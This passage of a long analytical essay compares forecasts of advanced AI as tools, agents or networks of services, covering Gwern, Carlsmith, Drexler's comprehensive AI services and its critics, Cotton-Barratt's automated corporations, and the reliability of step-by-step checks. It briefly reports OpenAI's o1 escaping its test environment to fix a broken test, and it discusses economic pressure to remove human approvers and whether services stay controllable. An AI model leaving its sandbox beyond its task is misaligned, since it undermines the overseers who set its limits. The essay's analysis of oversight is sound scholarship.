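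Later systems support Karnofsky's claim about the engineering, since the same language model can serve as a tool or an agent depending on its scaffolding. But people can also turn the tool into an agent in an afternoon. Whether advanced AI stays a tool therefore depends less on what programmers can build than on whether users have good reasons to let it act on its own.

### The cost of waiting for people

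Gwern gives two arguments for agents. The economic argument is that people are slow. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a stock-trading system, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the system's speed.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose an AI does a job in 200 steps of 5 seconds each, and a person takes two minutes to approve each step.

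| Arrangement (invented numbers) | AI's working time | Time spent on approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves anything | 16 min 40 s | None | About 17 min |
| A person approves every step | 16 min 40 s | 6 h 40 min | About 7 h |
| A person approves every step, and the AI is ten times faster | 1 min 40 s | 6 h 40 min | About 6 h 42 min |
| A person approves only the finished job | 16 min 40 s | 2 min | About 19 min |

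When a person approves every step, approval takes 96% of the time. A model ten times faster would save only a quarter of an hour, while removing the person would save more than six and a half hours. As models improve, approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the pressure to remove the approver grows.

The last row weakens the argument, though. Most of the gain comes from letting the AI work between checks, and a single check at the end reduces that gain very little. This arrangement suits work that a person can inspect before it takes effect, such as a draft contract or a change to a program. It fails where each step has immediate consequences, as in trading or driving, because a review afterwards does little good.

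Mistakes also cost money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approvers cost 60 dollars an hour, so that checking every step costs 400 dollars a job. If one unchecked job in fifty contains an error that costs 10,000 dollars, the average loss is 200 dollars a job, and checking costs more than it saves. If the error costs 50,000 dollars, the average loss is 1,000 dollars a job, and checking saves money, provided that the approvers catch most of the errors. The choice therefore depends on the cost of errors as well as on speed. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in under an hour through faulty automated trading. Gwern comments that no firm in that business could realistically involve many people in its decisions, so people could not find the fault before the losses mounted.

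People can also become poor checkers. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs suggested moves and the people chose among them. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, games were increasingly decided by the human partners' errors, including clicks on the wrong square. The same may happen wherever the machine's judgement is better than the reviewer's and the reviewer is out of practice. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so everyone could see when the people had stopped helping. This is much harder to see in most offices, so an organisation may keep its reviewers long after they stop helping, or dismiss them while they are still needed.

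Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to persist because customers want results. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a means of reaching the destination.

### The gain from choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents should become more intelligent than tools, as well as faster, because a system that can choose what to compute and what to look at learns more from the same effort.

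Suppose a part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take about 1,000 attempts. An engineer who starts at 500, then tries 250 or 750 depending on the result, halves the range each time and needs only 10. The gap widens as the acceptable error, ε, shrinks, because the number of tests is proportional to 1/ε when they are random and to the logarithm of 1/ε when they are chosen this way.

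Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. Within a single calculation, a neural network can give more attention to some parts of its input and spend longer on hard cases. During training, a system can select the examples it will learn most from. Software can try out designs for new networks and keep those that work. A system that acts in the world can run experiments to get data that no existing dataset contains.

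AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, is an example of learning by experiment. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then played against itself. Self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength because it reached positions that no human game had contained. A program that has only seen sensible games can be helpless against a silly move. Some goals are nearly impossible to learn from passive data. For example, a record of a robot arm moving at random would probably not include a single successful grip to copy.

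Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, and it will be better whenever an action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it leaves out the resources needed for training, which Gwern admits can be much greater for an agent.

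Most of Gwern's examples show that being able to choose helps a system learn, which is a weaker claim than that freedom to act in the world helps it learn. The engineer's binary search is a few lines of ordinary software that chooses every test for itself, but nobody would call it an agent. AlphaGo could act only on the Go board. A network that decides which part of a photograph to examine also makes a choice, but it pursues no goal over many steps in the world.

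Language models complicated the argument further. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting what came next in a fixed body of text and had no chance to experiment. It still became the most versatile system of its time, which counts against the expectation that passive learners would fall behind. Yet Gwern noticed that GPT-3 could also imitate agents very well, since people with goals had written its training text. From 2024, OpenAI and its rivals came much closer to what Gwern had predicted by using reinforcement learning to improve their models' mathematics and programming. In this method, a model tries many solutions and training favours those that succeed.

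But a model that explores millions of solutions by trial and error in training can be limited to answering questions when customers use it. Gwern's capability argument is therefore a good forecast of how developers would train advanced AI, but a much weaker guide to what they would sell.

### Carlsmith's three reasons

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the more cautious version of the case in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He asked whether people would build systems capable of agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, guided by a model of the world. He estimated an 80% chance of strong incentives to build such systems, assuming that by 2070 it is possible and affordable to build ones that are also highly capable and understand what power over people would bring.

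His first reason was that agents would be useful. Many valuable jobs, such as running a research project or a company, involve steps that depend on how earlier ones went. This overlaps with Gwern's economic argument, but it rests on the nature of the work rather than on speed, so it would still hold if the approver were cheap and tireless.

Carlsmith's next reason is that, with the techniques developers have, it may be easier to train one general agent and adapt it than to build a separate narrow system for each job, even if the narrow system would have done perfectly well. A buyer might then get an agent without having asked for one. Developers later came to train one large model for many uses, which fits the claim about generality but does not show that the general system that is easiest to build must also be an agent.

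Finally, a system may learn to plan without anyone setting out to teach it, if training rewards success on difficult tasks and planning helps with them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this claim strongly and offers cases as evidence. In one case, OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Nobody had suggested this method, so o1 did show initiative, but it was still working towards the goal that the testers had set. The case therefore supports the idea that training produces resourceful planning, but it is weak evidence that training produces a system with goals of its own.

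Carlsmith himself was unsure about the concept of agency, and listed confusion over such abstractions among the most likely ways that arguments like his could mislead. His 80% estimate also concerns incentives, which a law, a disaster or a cheaper alternative could counteract. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, proposed such an alternative, arguing that general agents would add little to a good collection of services.

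### Two forecasts with dates

Leaders of technology companies later turned the general case into testable predictions. In his November 2023 essay "AI is about to completely change how you use computers", Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted that within five years people would no longer need a different application for each task. Instead, they would tell their device in everyday language what they wanted, and an agent that knew a great deal about them would do it.

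This is almost exactly Maes's forecast. Gates's agent is personal, takes the initiative, works across applications and improves as it learns its user's habits. He contrasted it with Clippy, Microsoft's much-disliked animated paper clip. Nwana and Ndumu had cited a version of Clippy as evidence that people might not want such help. Gates also wrote that users would always make the final decisions. Taken literally, that makes his agent partly a tool, because a person approves the choices that matter. His five years run until November 2028, so it will be too early to call the forecast wrong before then.

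Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a much earlier date. In a January 2025 post called "Reflections", he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. Some companies certainly gave agents work in 2025, which could be called joining the workforce. Confirming a material change in output would require finding it in the companies' results and separating it from the effects of everything else that changed. Altman wrote only that this "may" happen, so a failure would count against him less than if he had made a firm prediction.

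Both men had an interest in the outcome. Gates remained an adviser to Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, and Altman was about to sell agents. A seller's forecast is partly an announcement of what the company will build, so it is better evidence of which products will appear than of whether customers will want them.

### Acting for someone is not the same as being an employee

Gwern's economic argument shows that people often want a result without having to supervise the work. AI employees, as forecast, would also stay on after finishing a task, remember it and be able to take on a different kind of work the next day. Demand for results does not by itself create demand for any of these things.

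Gwern's own examples show that an agent can act without approval and still be limited to one task. The driver who wants to be at the destination can hire a self-driving taxi, which acts without approval but only drives. Trading programs act in fractions of a second within limits their owners set. The Kasbah agent had a price range and a deadline, and its job ended once the album sold. Even Maes's mechanic only services her car and returns it, and does not manage her other affairs.

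In Bostrom's terms, the drawbacks of waiting are a reason to prefer genies to oracles, but not a reason to want a sovereign. A genie can also be very narrow. An insurer that wants to pay claims for spoiled food in seconds needs only a system that can pay those claims.

The case for agents therefore needs other arguments. Bostrom argued for generality on the grounds that tasks are too varied and change too quickly for separate software, as when an insurer receives a claim for a burst pipe and then one for spoiled food. Maes argued for persistence. An assistant that has worked with someone for a year knows things that a new one would have to ask about, and both kinds of overload she described get worse if the user must explain everything each time. These advantages are real, but they are matters of degree. A company can instead keep the knowledge in a shared database that any system can read,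 so no single system has to persist.

A system with access to everything is harder to test than one that can only issue refunds, and it can do more damage when it goes wrong. Shneiderman's question about who took the bad photographs also becomes harder to answer as the system's job gets broader.

Modern AI models can also be general while being used for narrow jobs, a combination that neither Good nor Maes described. A single language model can write a contract, plan a journey and correct a program, so it has the generality that Bostrom wanted. A company can then build a hundred narrow products on that model, each of which does one job and keeps no memory of it. Buyers get something close to Maes's mechanic, even though the model the developer owns is closer to Good's machine.

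## The case for a network of AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general AI would arrive as an expanding collection of services, with agents as one kind of product among many. Drexler is best known for promoting nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects with atomic precision. He first circulated the report as a series of documents between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to debates among people working on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom also worked, published them together in January 2019.

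Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, drew a parallel between Drexler's work on nanotechnology and his work on AI. Drexler had favoured a precise method of manufacturing over tiny machines that copy themselves, and he likewise favoured an AI research process that produces better systems over a single system that improves itself.

### What counts as a service

Drexler proposed AI services that people or other programs could use. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) specified that each service would take bounded time and resources. He was arguing against what he called the AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single system that could do almost anything, pursued its own goals in the world and rewrote itself to become more capable.

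Drexler's standard example was translation. A translation system would do better if it knew more about history, chemistry and human motives. It might therefore end up knowing more about the world than any person does, but it would still only turn text in one language into text in another. Drexler concluded that superhuman knowledge does not require an agent.

In the talk, Drexler said he would call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world and seems to aim at a goal. He said many useful services meet this definition, including self-driving cars. His forecast therefore includes many agents in the sense used here, and the success of one does not refute it. He did think one kind was unnecessary, the open-ended agent that rewrites itself.

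He believed people expected that kind because the only highly intelligent beings they knew were human. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, treats this rejection of anthropomorphism as central to it. People learn a job and do it with the same brain, whereas AI developers routinely separate learning from doing. They can release software that no longer learns and train its successor elsewhere. They can also pool experience from many machines. Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A thousand cars that send their data to one training centre gather experience a thousand times as fast as a single car, and each bears a thousandth of the cost of training, so a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete.

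The report is partly a recommendation, and only its descriptive part can count as a forecast. Drexler thought the services model described how people were already developing AI, and he urged them to keep to it because it seemed safer.

### Research without an agent at the centre

Drexler accepted Good's idea that AI could speed up its own development until progress became explosive, but he disagreed about what would drive the process. He argued that no single system had to improve itself. He assumed that advances in AI would let people automate and speed up human tasks, one after another. These would include the tasks people still do in AI research, so advances in AI would speed up that research, which would then produce further advances.

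AI research looks suitable for automation by separate services because it consists of many different jobs. People develop training methods, create benchmarks, search for better network designs and plan new chips. To turn the results into products, they also consult clients, build prototypes, run tests and monitor the finished system. These jobs are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything.

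Researchers had already automated some of this work by 2017, using AI to find network designs and training procedures that beat those made by hand. In the talk, Drexler said that a senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, would always need human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind researchers then published a method that outperformed people at the task. But people still had to define what the software searched through, and Drexler expected research to depend on human insight for some time.

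By Amdahl's law, the tasks left to people would increasingly limit the loop's speed, so most of the acceleration would come as the last of them were automated. Drexler's argument doesn't depend on the order or pace of automation, so he forecasts the route to the explosion without giving a date.

He also argued that a system would need to be very good at developing AI before it could turn itself into a superhuman agent. Its owners could immediately use that ability in their ordinary research, where people could inspect each part of the process. He thought sealing the whole research operation inside one agent would be harder and would gain them nothing.

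Drexler argued that faster research need not mean less human control, because basic research and its applications need different amounts of supervision. A better training algorithm has no effect on the world until someone uses it, so people could let that work run quickly. A product needs human guidance anyway, since its developers have to find out what customers want. This argument is persuasive for any one product but less reassuring overall, because a laboratory that can produce better algorithms every week can also produce dangerous systems faster than anyone can examine them. Drexler conceded that AI services would make it easier to build the agents he thought unnecessary, and would give more power to people with bad intentions.

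### How narrow services add up to general ability

A collection of services will always lack something, but if one of them can build new services on request, the collection can eventually do any task that AI can do. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, and explained in the talk that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

A network of AI services has to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggested imagining all tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of that space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services cover larger regions, and gaps represent kinds of tasks that no service can yet do.

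Engineers already had a way to build such a space. A neural network can turn a picture, a sentence or a product into a list of numbers, known as a vector or embedding, and training gives similar things similar vectors. Drexler proposed training the vectors for tasks and services together, so that each task's vector would be close to those of the services that do it well. Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. For two vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, which equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

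Suppose an insurer describes each task by three numbers that measure how much it involves text, images and sound. The insurer has three services and sends each task to the most similar one if the similarity is at least 0.7.

| Task (invented numbers) | Document reader (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Photo assessor (0, 1, 0) | Translator (1, 0, 0) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a photographed receipt (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Goes to the document reader |
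| Translate a typed letter (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | Goes to the translator |
| Diagnose a fridge from a recording of its hum (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.28 | Goes to the service that builds services |

The receipt scores 0.96 with the document reader because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Nothing is close to the fridge recording, so the building service collects recordings of healthy and faulty fridges, trains a new model, tests it and adds it to the space at (0.28, 0, 0.96). The next fridge recording goes straight to this new service. Then a customer sends a video of a rattling washing machine, at (0, 0.28, 0.96). Its similarity to the fridge service is 0.92. Nobody has trained the fridge service on washing machines, but the building service can adapt it with far fewer recordings than it would need to train a new model from scratch.

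Drexler pictured the services that build new services as a layer of larger tiles beneath the first. They cover more ground but respond slowly, because the first customer to need a missing service has to wait while it is trained. Someone also has to pay for the training. If the building services fail too, the task passes to a deeper layer of automated research systems, which try out new network designs, training methods and data.

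Finding the nearest vector was already practical at large scale. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. Drexler added that the picture of tiles would remain useful for thinking about general ability even if engineers found a better way to match tasks with services.

Matching a request to a service is easier than planning a task that needs several services. A shopper who wants a kettle needs one good match, but no narrow service closely matches a request such as "settle this claim". The claim has to be broken into smaller tasks and put in a sensible order, and the plan may have to change if, for example, the receipt is for a different fridge. Drexler gave this job to services that coordinate other services. He and his critics mostly disagreed about whether such a coordinator could remain a bounded service.

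### Why Drexler expected this form

Drexler's first argument was that organisations already have superhuman abilities. Adam Smith described how workers who divided up the making of pins far outproduced people working alone. A modern chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who can deal with customers. Each group can learn its subject without knowing much about the others, and the managers who coordinate them need to know only a little about each. Drexler saw almost no benefit in merging these jobs. A single system that did all of them would have to contain the same divisions, and people would no longer be able to see them.

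The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. People specialise partly because nobody lives long enough to learn everything and a chemist cannot copy her knowledge into an accountant's head. Drexler thought similar considerations applied to machine learning, but developers can train one model on both chemistry and accounting and copy it as often as they like. Specialised models therefore need some other advantage, such as lower running costs.

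He had better evidence from a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks called experts. A managing component picked a few experts to process each fragment of a sentence. The developers trained the experts together as parts of one system, and the experts came to specialise in different features of language without anyone choosing their roles. The design let engineers increase a model's capacity up to a thousandfold with little extra computation. The result is good evidence that capable systems divide their labour, but it doesn't show that they will consist of separate services with jobs that people can name.

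Drexler's boldest claim was that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". He argued that people value AI for tasks such as driving cars, designing spacecraft or proving theorems, and that if a collection of services can do all of these and build any service it lacks, an agent has nothing to add. This is nearly true by definition, because Drexler intended "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general". He wrote that anyone who thinks an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. The argument shows that an agent would not extend the range of possible tasks, but it leaves open whether an agent would be cheaper, quicker or less trouble, and Gwern's case for agents rested on advantages of that sort. Drexler himself expected that someone would build an AGI agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of building one.

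Services also seemed easier to control. One service can propose a plan while others, built separately, look for faults in it, and engineers can test each part before they use it. Drexler thought competition would help, because developers who optimise a system for a bounded task remove whatever doesn't contribute to that task. Such a system, he wrote, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is stronger for jobs like translation, where planning far ahead is useless, than for a service whose task is to make long-term plans.

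### Would one integrated system do better?

Many readers met these ideas through a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), a post with the same title as the report. Shah agreed that services would come first, because systems assembled from parts tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, but he doubted that they would stay ahead. In end-to-end training, developers train one network to turn raw input into the final result, instead of designing each stage separately. This method had already outperformed the structured approach in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be starting to do so in robotics. Shah therefore expected a single general system to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build it.

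Drexler replied by email that people believed unified agents were more flexible and efficient because of an "illusion of simplicity". Drawing a box around a system simplifies the diagram but leaves the contents as complicated as before. He argued that an AGI agent that improves itself must contain something equivalent to a complete automated research programme, and one that can do everything must contain the equivalent of every service. He considered end-to-end training a perfectly good way to produce individual services.

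This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an agent would be simple to design, but Shah's point was about performance. He argued that training can find ways to organise a system that its designers would not have thought of and need not understand. Shah later divided the disagreement into two questions. He and Drexler disagreed on the first, which was whether advanced systems would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque. They were closer on the second, which was whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals of its own, because Shah thought it might well stick to bounded tasks.

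Ngo illustrated the objection to modular systems with his own writing. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had built up from conversations and reading and revised as he wrote. He could not see how to divide that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to combine them in one system, and better still if that system can pick up a new task quickly without retraining, at which point he no longer considered it a service.

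Ngo accepted that an advanced system might contain modules, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does. Without that requirement, he argued, each lobe of the human brain would also count as a service. The translation system with its self-organised experts fits Ngo's account at least as well as Drexler's.

Ngo also thought that a system for combining services in new tasks would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow complicated plans for a long time. It could then use the bounded services beneath it to pursue unbounded goals. He guessed Drexler would reply that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services, but noted that this again raises the question of whether such a division can compete with an integrated system. Ngo summarised the dilemma by saying that powerful services are hard to make safe, and that weak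 ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

In the comments below Shah's summary, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked what would stop someone from assembling an agent out of services. A person could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and give both access to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler would probably not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. It is still an agent by the definition used here. Dai's question also casts doubt on Drexler's hope that superhuman services would exist for some time before dangerous agents did, so that people could use the services to prepare defences. If such agents are easy to assemble, there may be almost no time in between.

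The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report later in 2019 and was more sympathetic. He thought Drexler was right that a system built with the methods of the time would have to learn from records of what people had tried, and would offer its plans to a person who might do somewhat better as a result. But he thought this would be less effective than an agent like those in Bostrom's book, so people would still want to build the agent eventually. Alexander wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler would presumably answer that the services could produce equally good plans, and that senior people would rather choose between plans than give up the choice. The claim about equally good plans assumes that services can match an agent's performance, which Shah and Ngo doubted.

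### What language models changed

In the 2018 talk, Drexler discussed the idea of one system that learns about everything in the world by pursuing a single objective. "I don't think that's a coherent idea," he said. He could not see what reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, or why anyone would regard them as one task. In February 2019, a month after his report, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next piece of text. That single task covered both chemistry and ancient Greek, because people have written about chemistry and in ancient Greek, but it did not cover controlling robots.

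Ngo later named the two approaches in *AGI safety from first principles*. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for every task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand a new task with little or no specific training by drawing on what it learned before. Drexler had expected the task-based approach to achieve a great deal. Developers of large language models took the generalisation-based approach, which was particularly useful for tasks with few examples to learn from.

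This changed what happens when no existing service covers a task. The insurer with the fridge recording no longer has to start by training a new model. It can describe the problem to a general model that handles sound, perhaps with a few examples, and get an answer the same afternoon. In Drexler's picture of services as tiles on a floor, a general model is one enormous tile that covers most of the floor. Smaller models are still useful where they are cheaper or more accurate, but the service that builds new models has become much less important, because a written instruction is often enough.

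Drexler reviewed the report section by section in 2023. He thought its abstract model still described AI development and use quite well, but acknowledged that the technology was very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems supplying specialised services, whereas a single kind of model now translated, summarised, wrote programs and answered medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role with extra training or a well-written instruction.

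He still saw no good argument for building powerful unitary AGI agents, but he thought language models had made general agents easier to build than he had supposed and that someone would probably build them. He also conceded that these models had significantly weakened his argument about complexity, though not decisively, because one system could now contain a very wide range of abilities without anyone having to design and connect them. He found the models' ability to imitate people far from reassuring, because a model that can play many characters can also play a dangerous one.

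Drexler's account of research had held up better. By 2023 developers were using language models to generate training data for other language models and to evaluate their answers, and no model was rewriting itself. Drexler noted that the fast, self-reinforcing research he had described had not yet begun. This part of his forecast still applies almost entirely to general-purpose models, because it never required the automated researchers to be narrow. If a general agent does each of the tasks in turn, AI still speeds up its own progress through an organised research process, and the improvement appears in the next model rather than in the agent that did the work.

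Drexler's separation of learning from competence holds only in part. Developers still release models as fixed versions, as he described. But a language model can pick up a new task from examples in its instructions, and scaffolding can store notes for it to use later. Shah warned in 2019 that the worrying systems would be those that learn or plan while in use, and that Drexler's distinction did not address them.

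The claims that fared worst were all based on the narrow systems of 2018. In the report, Drexler called generality "a challenge, not a default" and expected AGI agents, unlike services, to require conceptual breakthroughs. But general models arrived long before anyone had built narrow ones for the full range of tasks. Shah and Ngo had also expected services to come first, so Shah's argument about end-to-end training proved better than his forecast. Turning a general model into an agent then took little more than the scaffolding Dai had described. The weakest part of the forecast seems to be the prediction of a long period with superhuman services but no general agents.

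Supporters can still point to how people first used powerful AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credited Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that humanity would first meet powerful AI as a group of improving services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is right about the experience of most users, who asked for a translation or a piece of code and got one. But the same model usually supplied both, which Drexler had found hard to imagine. The issue's headline, "My agents are working. Are yours?", also suggests that Clark was using AI as agents by then.

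Drexler (2023), in *The Open Agency Model*, proposed a more structured arrangement than his earlier scheme, in which each task goes to the nearest service. He recommended "open agencies" for important work that combines human guidance with AI planning and action. Some models would suggest plans, others would criticise them, people would choose among them, and further systems would carry out the chosen plan. The same general model could fill several of these roles, with different instructions and information in each. He thought this stable delegation was closer to what developers were building than his earlier scheme was.

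## The case for companies automated one workflow at a time

Companies would be the main buyers of Drexler's services, and they might automate themselves almost completely without taking on anything like an AI employee. Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined how this could happen in *A brief history of the automated corporation: Looking back from 2041*, an essay he published in November 2024 in his online newsletter, *Strange Cities*. According to Forethought, a research group that publishes some of his work, Cotton-Barratt is a mathematician who used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Bostrom and Drexler did.

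### A history written from 2041

In the story, which is narrated from 2041, companies automated pieces of work. Some of those pieces briefly used a specialised agent, but no general agent stayed in a job from one year to the next. The narrator recalls that people had wrongly expected AI workers to resemble human ones. They had thought demand would lead the AI laboratories to make agents "which can then be deployed to various problems".

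| Period in the story | What companies automate | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 2020s | Single tasks, after staff get used to consulting AI and managers rebuild workflows around it | Most of the work, while their employers record exactly what they want from each task |
| Early to mid 2030s | The choice of what to automate next, on the advice of specialised AI systems | At first they watch for errors, and later they only arrange how the workflows fit together |
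| 2032 | The first whole companies without human workers, "mostly gimmicks" | They sit on boards that do much of the managing |
| The next few years | Management | They sit on boards and do the tasks that suit people best |
| Late 2030s | Most of the remaining physical work, with cheap general-purpose robots | They hold the posts that the law reserves for people |
| 2041 | The planning and building of most new companies | They hold the same posts, but increasingly let AI do the job |

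Since Cotton-Barratt says the story is not a prediction, the order in which companies automate their work is more informative than the dates. They automate management late, after most of the work beneath it, and for some years many companies have a human board at the top, some human employees at the bottom and almost nobody in between. Leavitt and Whisler also expected computers to change middle management most, but they thought the people at the top would gain control.

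### Why each change would pay

In this story, a company can become AI-run without anyone deciding that it should, as people repeatedly decide that one more piece of work would be cheaper if a machine did it. An insurer might start by asking customers to enter the date of a power cut and the price of the spoiled food in separate boxes on a form, because software reads these more reliably than customers' letters. This saves a little money immediately and makes the next change easier, because software can now compare the date with weather records.

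Simon's choice between adapting a machine and simplifying its surroundings explains much of this. Cotton-Barratt's managers simplify office work for machines, much as railway builders levelled rough ground for trains. They reshape tasks into forms that machines are known to handle well, often with ready-made software, and then give machines more of the work. People keep the tasks that don't fit until the machines improve or someone finds a way to reshape those tasks too.

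Companies' records also help with automation. An insurer with thousands of settlement letters, and the corrections its staff made to them, can use these to show a model what it wants and to test whether a new model is better. A general agent could read the same records, so they are not an argument against agents, but they do favour large companies. In the story, the firms with the most data on good management are in the best position to start new firms, and huge conglomerates form before regulators break them up.

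A company divided into services can hand its wrongdoing to a separate supplier. After a series of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of AI services liable if they help a client break the law. The leading suppliers then refuse such work, but smaller ones with weaker systems accept it, so a dishonest firm can use them for its unscrupulous work and buy the best services for everything else. When a client gets caught, the small supplier goes bankrupt, but its owners still make money on average. This part of the story is plausible because it requires only limited liability and a customer willing to pay.

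### Agency in separate parts

In "Decomposing Agency" (July 2024), Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas had already set out a theory that makes such a company easier to understand. They argued that because humans are unitary agents, people wrongly assume AI agents must be too.

They listed four things that an agent generally needs: goals, such as wanting a cup of tea; situational awareness, such as knowing where the kettle is; planning capacity, to work out that it should go downstairs and put the kettle on; and implementation capacity, such as the hands and legs to do it. A person has all four, and they may be hard to tell apart inside a brain, but they don't have to be in the same system. For example, someone who sees a career coach keeps the goal, most of the knowledge and the ability to act, while the coach provides the planning. A doctor treating a patient in a coma provides almost everything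 except the goal.

A public company and its board are a fuller example. The company as a legal entity has a goal, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas take to be maximising value for its shareholders, but it cannot notice anything or make a plan. Its directors, who have a legal duty to serve that goal, do the planning. When they need a new chief executive, they learn from employees what has gone wrong under the old one and perhaps hire a headhunting firm to find out who is available. They choose a candidate, whom the company appoints and pays. No part could have done the whole job alone, yet the company can pursue the same goal for decades while every director, manager and clerk is replaced.

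AI could take over any of these parts without the others. One system might summarise the sales figures for the directors, another might propose three plans, and ordinary software might carry out the plan the directors choose. Later, the board might let a model choose between plans according to a written statement of what shareholders want. The company would pursue its goal more or less as before, and it would be a group agent in the sense used here, although none of its systems resembled an employee.

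Cotton-Barratt and Douglas thought that a system could in principle plan well without having goals of its own, just as people can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. They were less sure about practice, because developers who train a system to plan well in every field might give it goals by accident or on purpose.

Separation also has a drawback, because the parts must pass information to one another. A board that decides from a five-page summary misses most of what the claims handlers know. One reader of the essay pointed out that planning includes deciding what to find out, so a planner that cannot direct the search for information will plan worse. He expected parts that had developed together to work better than parts from different suppliers. Another reader thought that a government afraid of falling behind in an arms race would probably find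 a unitary agent the fastest thing to build.

The theory maps the possible designs but does not predict which will prevail. Its authors, who acknowledge Drexler as a major inspiration, expected people to build every kind of system on the map unless they deliberately chose not to. A year later, one author admitted that the essay raised many more questions than it answered.

### Fifty steps, with and without checks

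Splitting a job between separate systems means the work can be checked at each handover, an advantage that is easier to calculate than others.

Suppose processing a claim takes 50 steps, a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. If a check after every step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the same model's chance of finishing correctly rises to about 90%.

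Checks can also spoil correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes an imperfect check by how often it catches an error (c), repairs an error it has caught (r), objects to correct work (f), and spoils the correct work it objected to (b). If a step goes right with probability p, checking changes its reliability to p + (1 − p)cr − pfb. The check therefore improves reliability only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. When p is 98%, there are 49 correct steps for every wrong one, so a checker has far more opportunities to do harm than good.

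| Check after each step (invented numbers) | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 36% |
| Repairs 90% of errors and never objects to correct work | 99.8% | 90% |
| Repairs 90% of errors, but objects to 1% of correct steps and spoils a fifth of those | 99.6% | 82% |
| Repairs 90% of errors, but objects to 5% of correct steps and spoils two fifths of those | 97.8% | 34% |

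The checker in the last row finds nine errors in ten and still leaves the insurer slightly worse off than no checker at all.

An insurer could instead inspect only the finished claim and start again if it was wrong. With a perfect final inspection, a 50-step workflow would take between two and three attempts on average, which is tolerable. This becomes impractical with 500 steps, because only about one attempt in 24,000 would succeed, whereas the workflow with good checks at every step would still finish 37% of the time. A final inspection also gives little indication of where an error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 attempts by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

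Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took checking to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out every move in one go had managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

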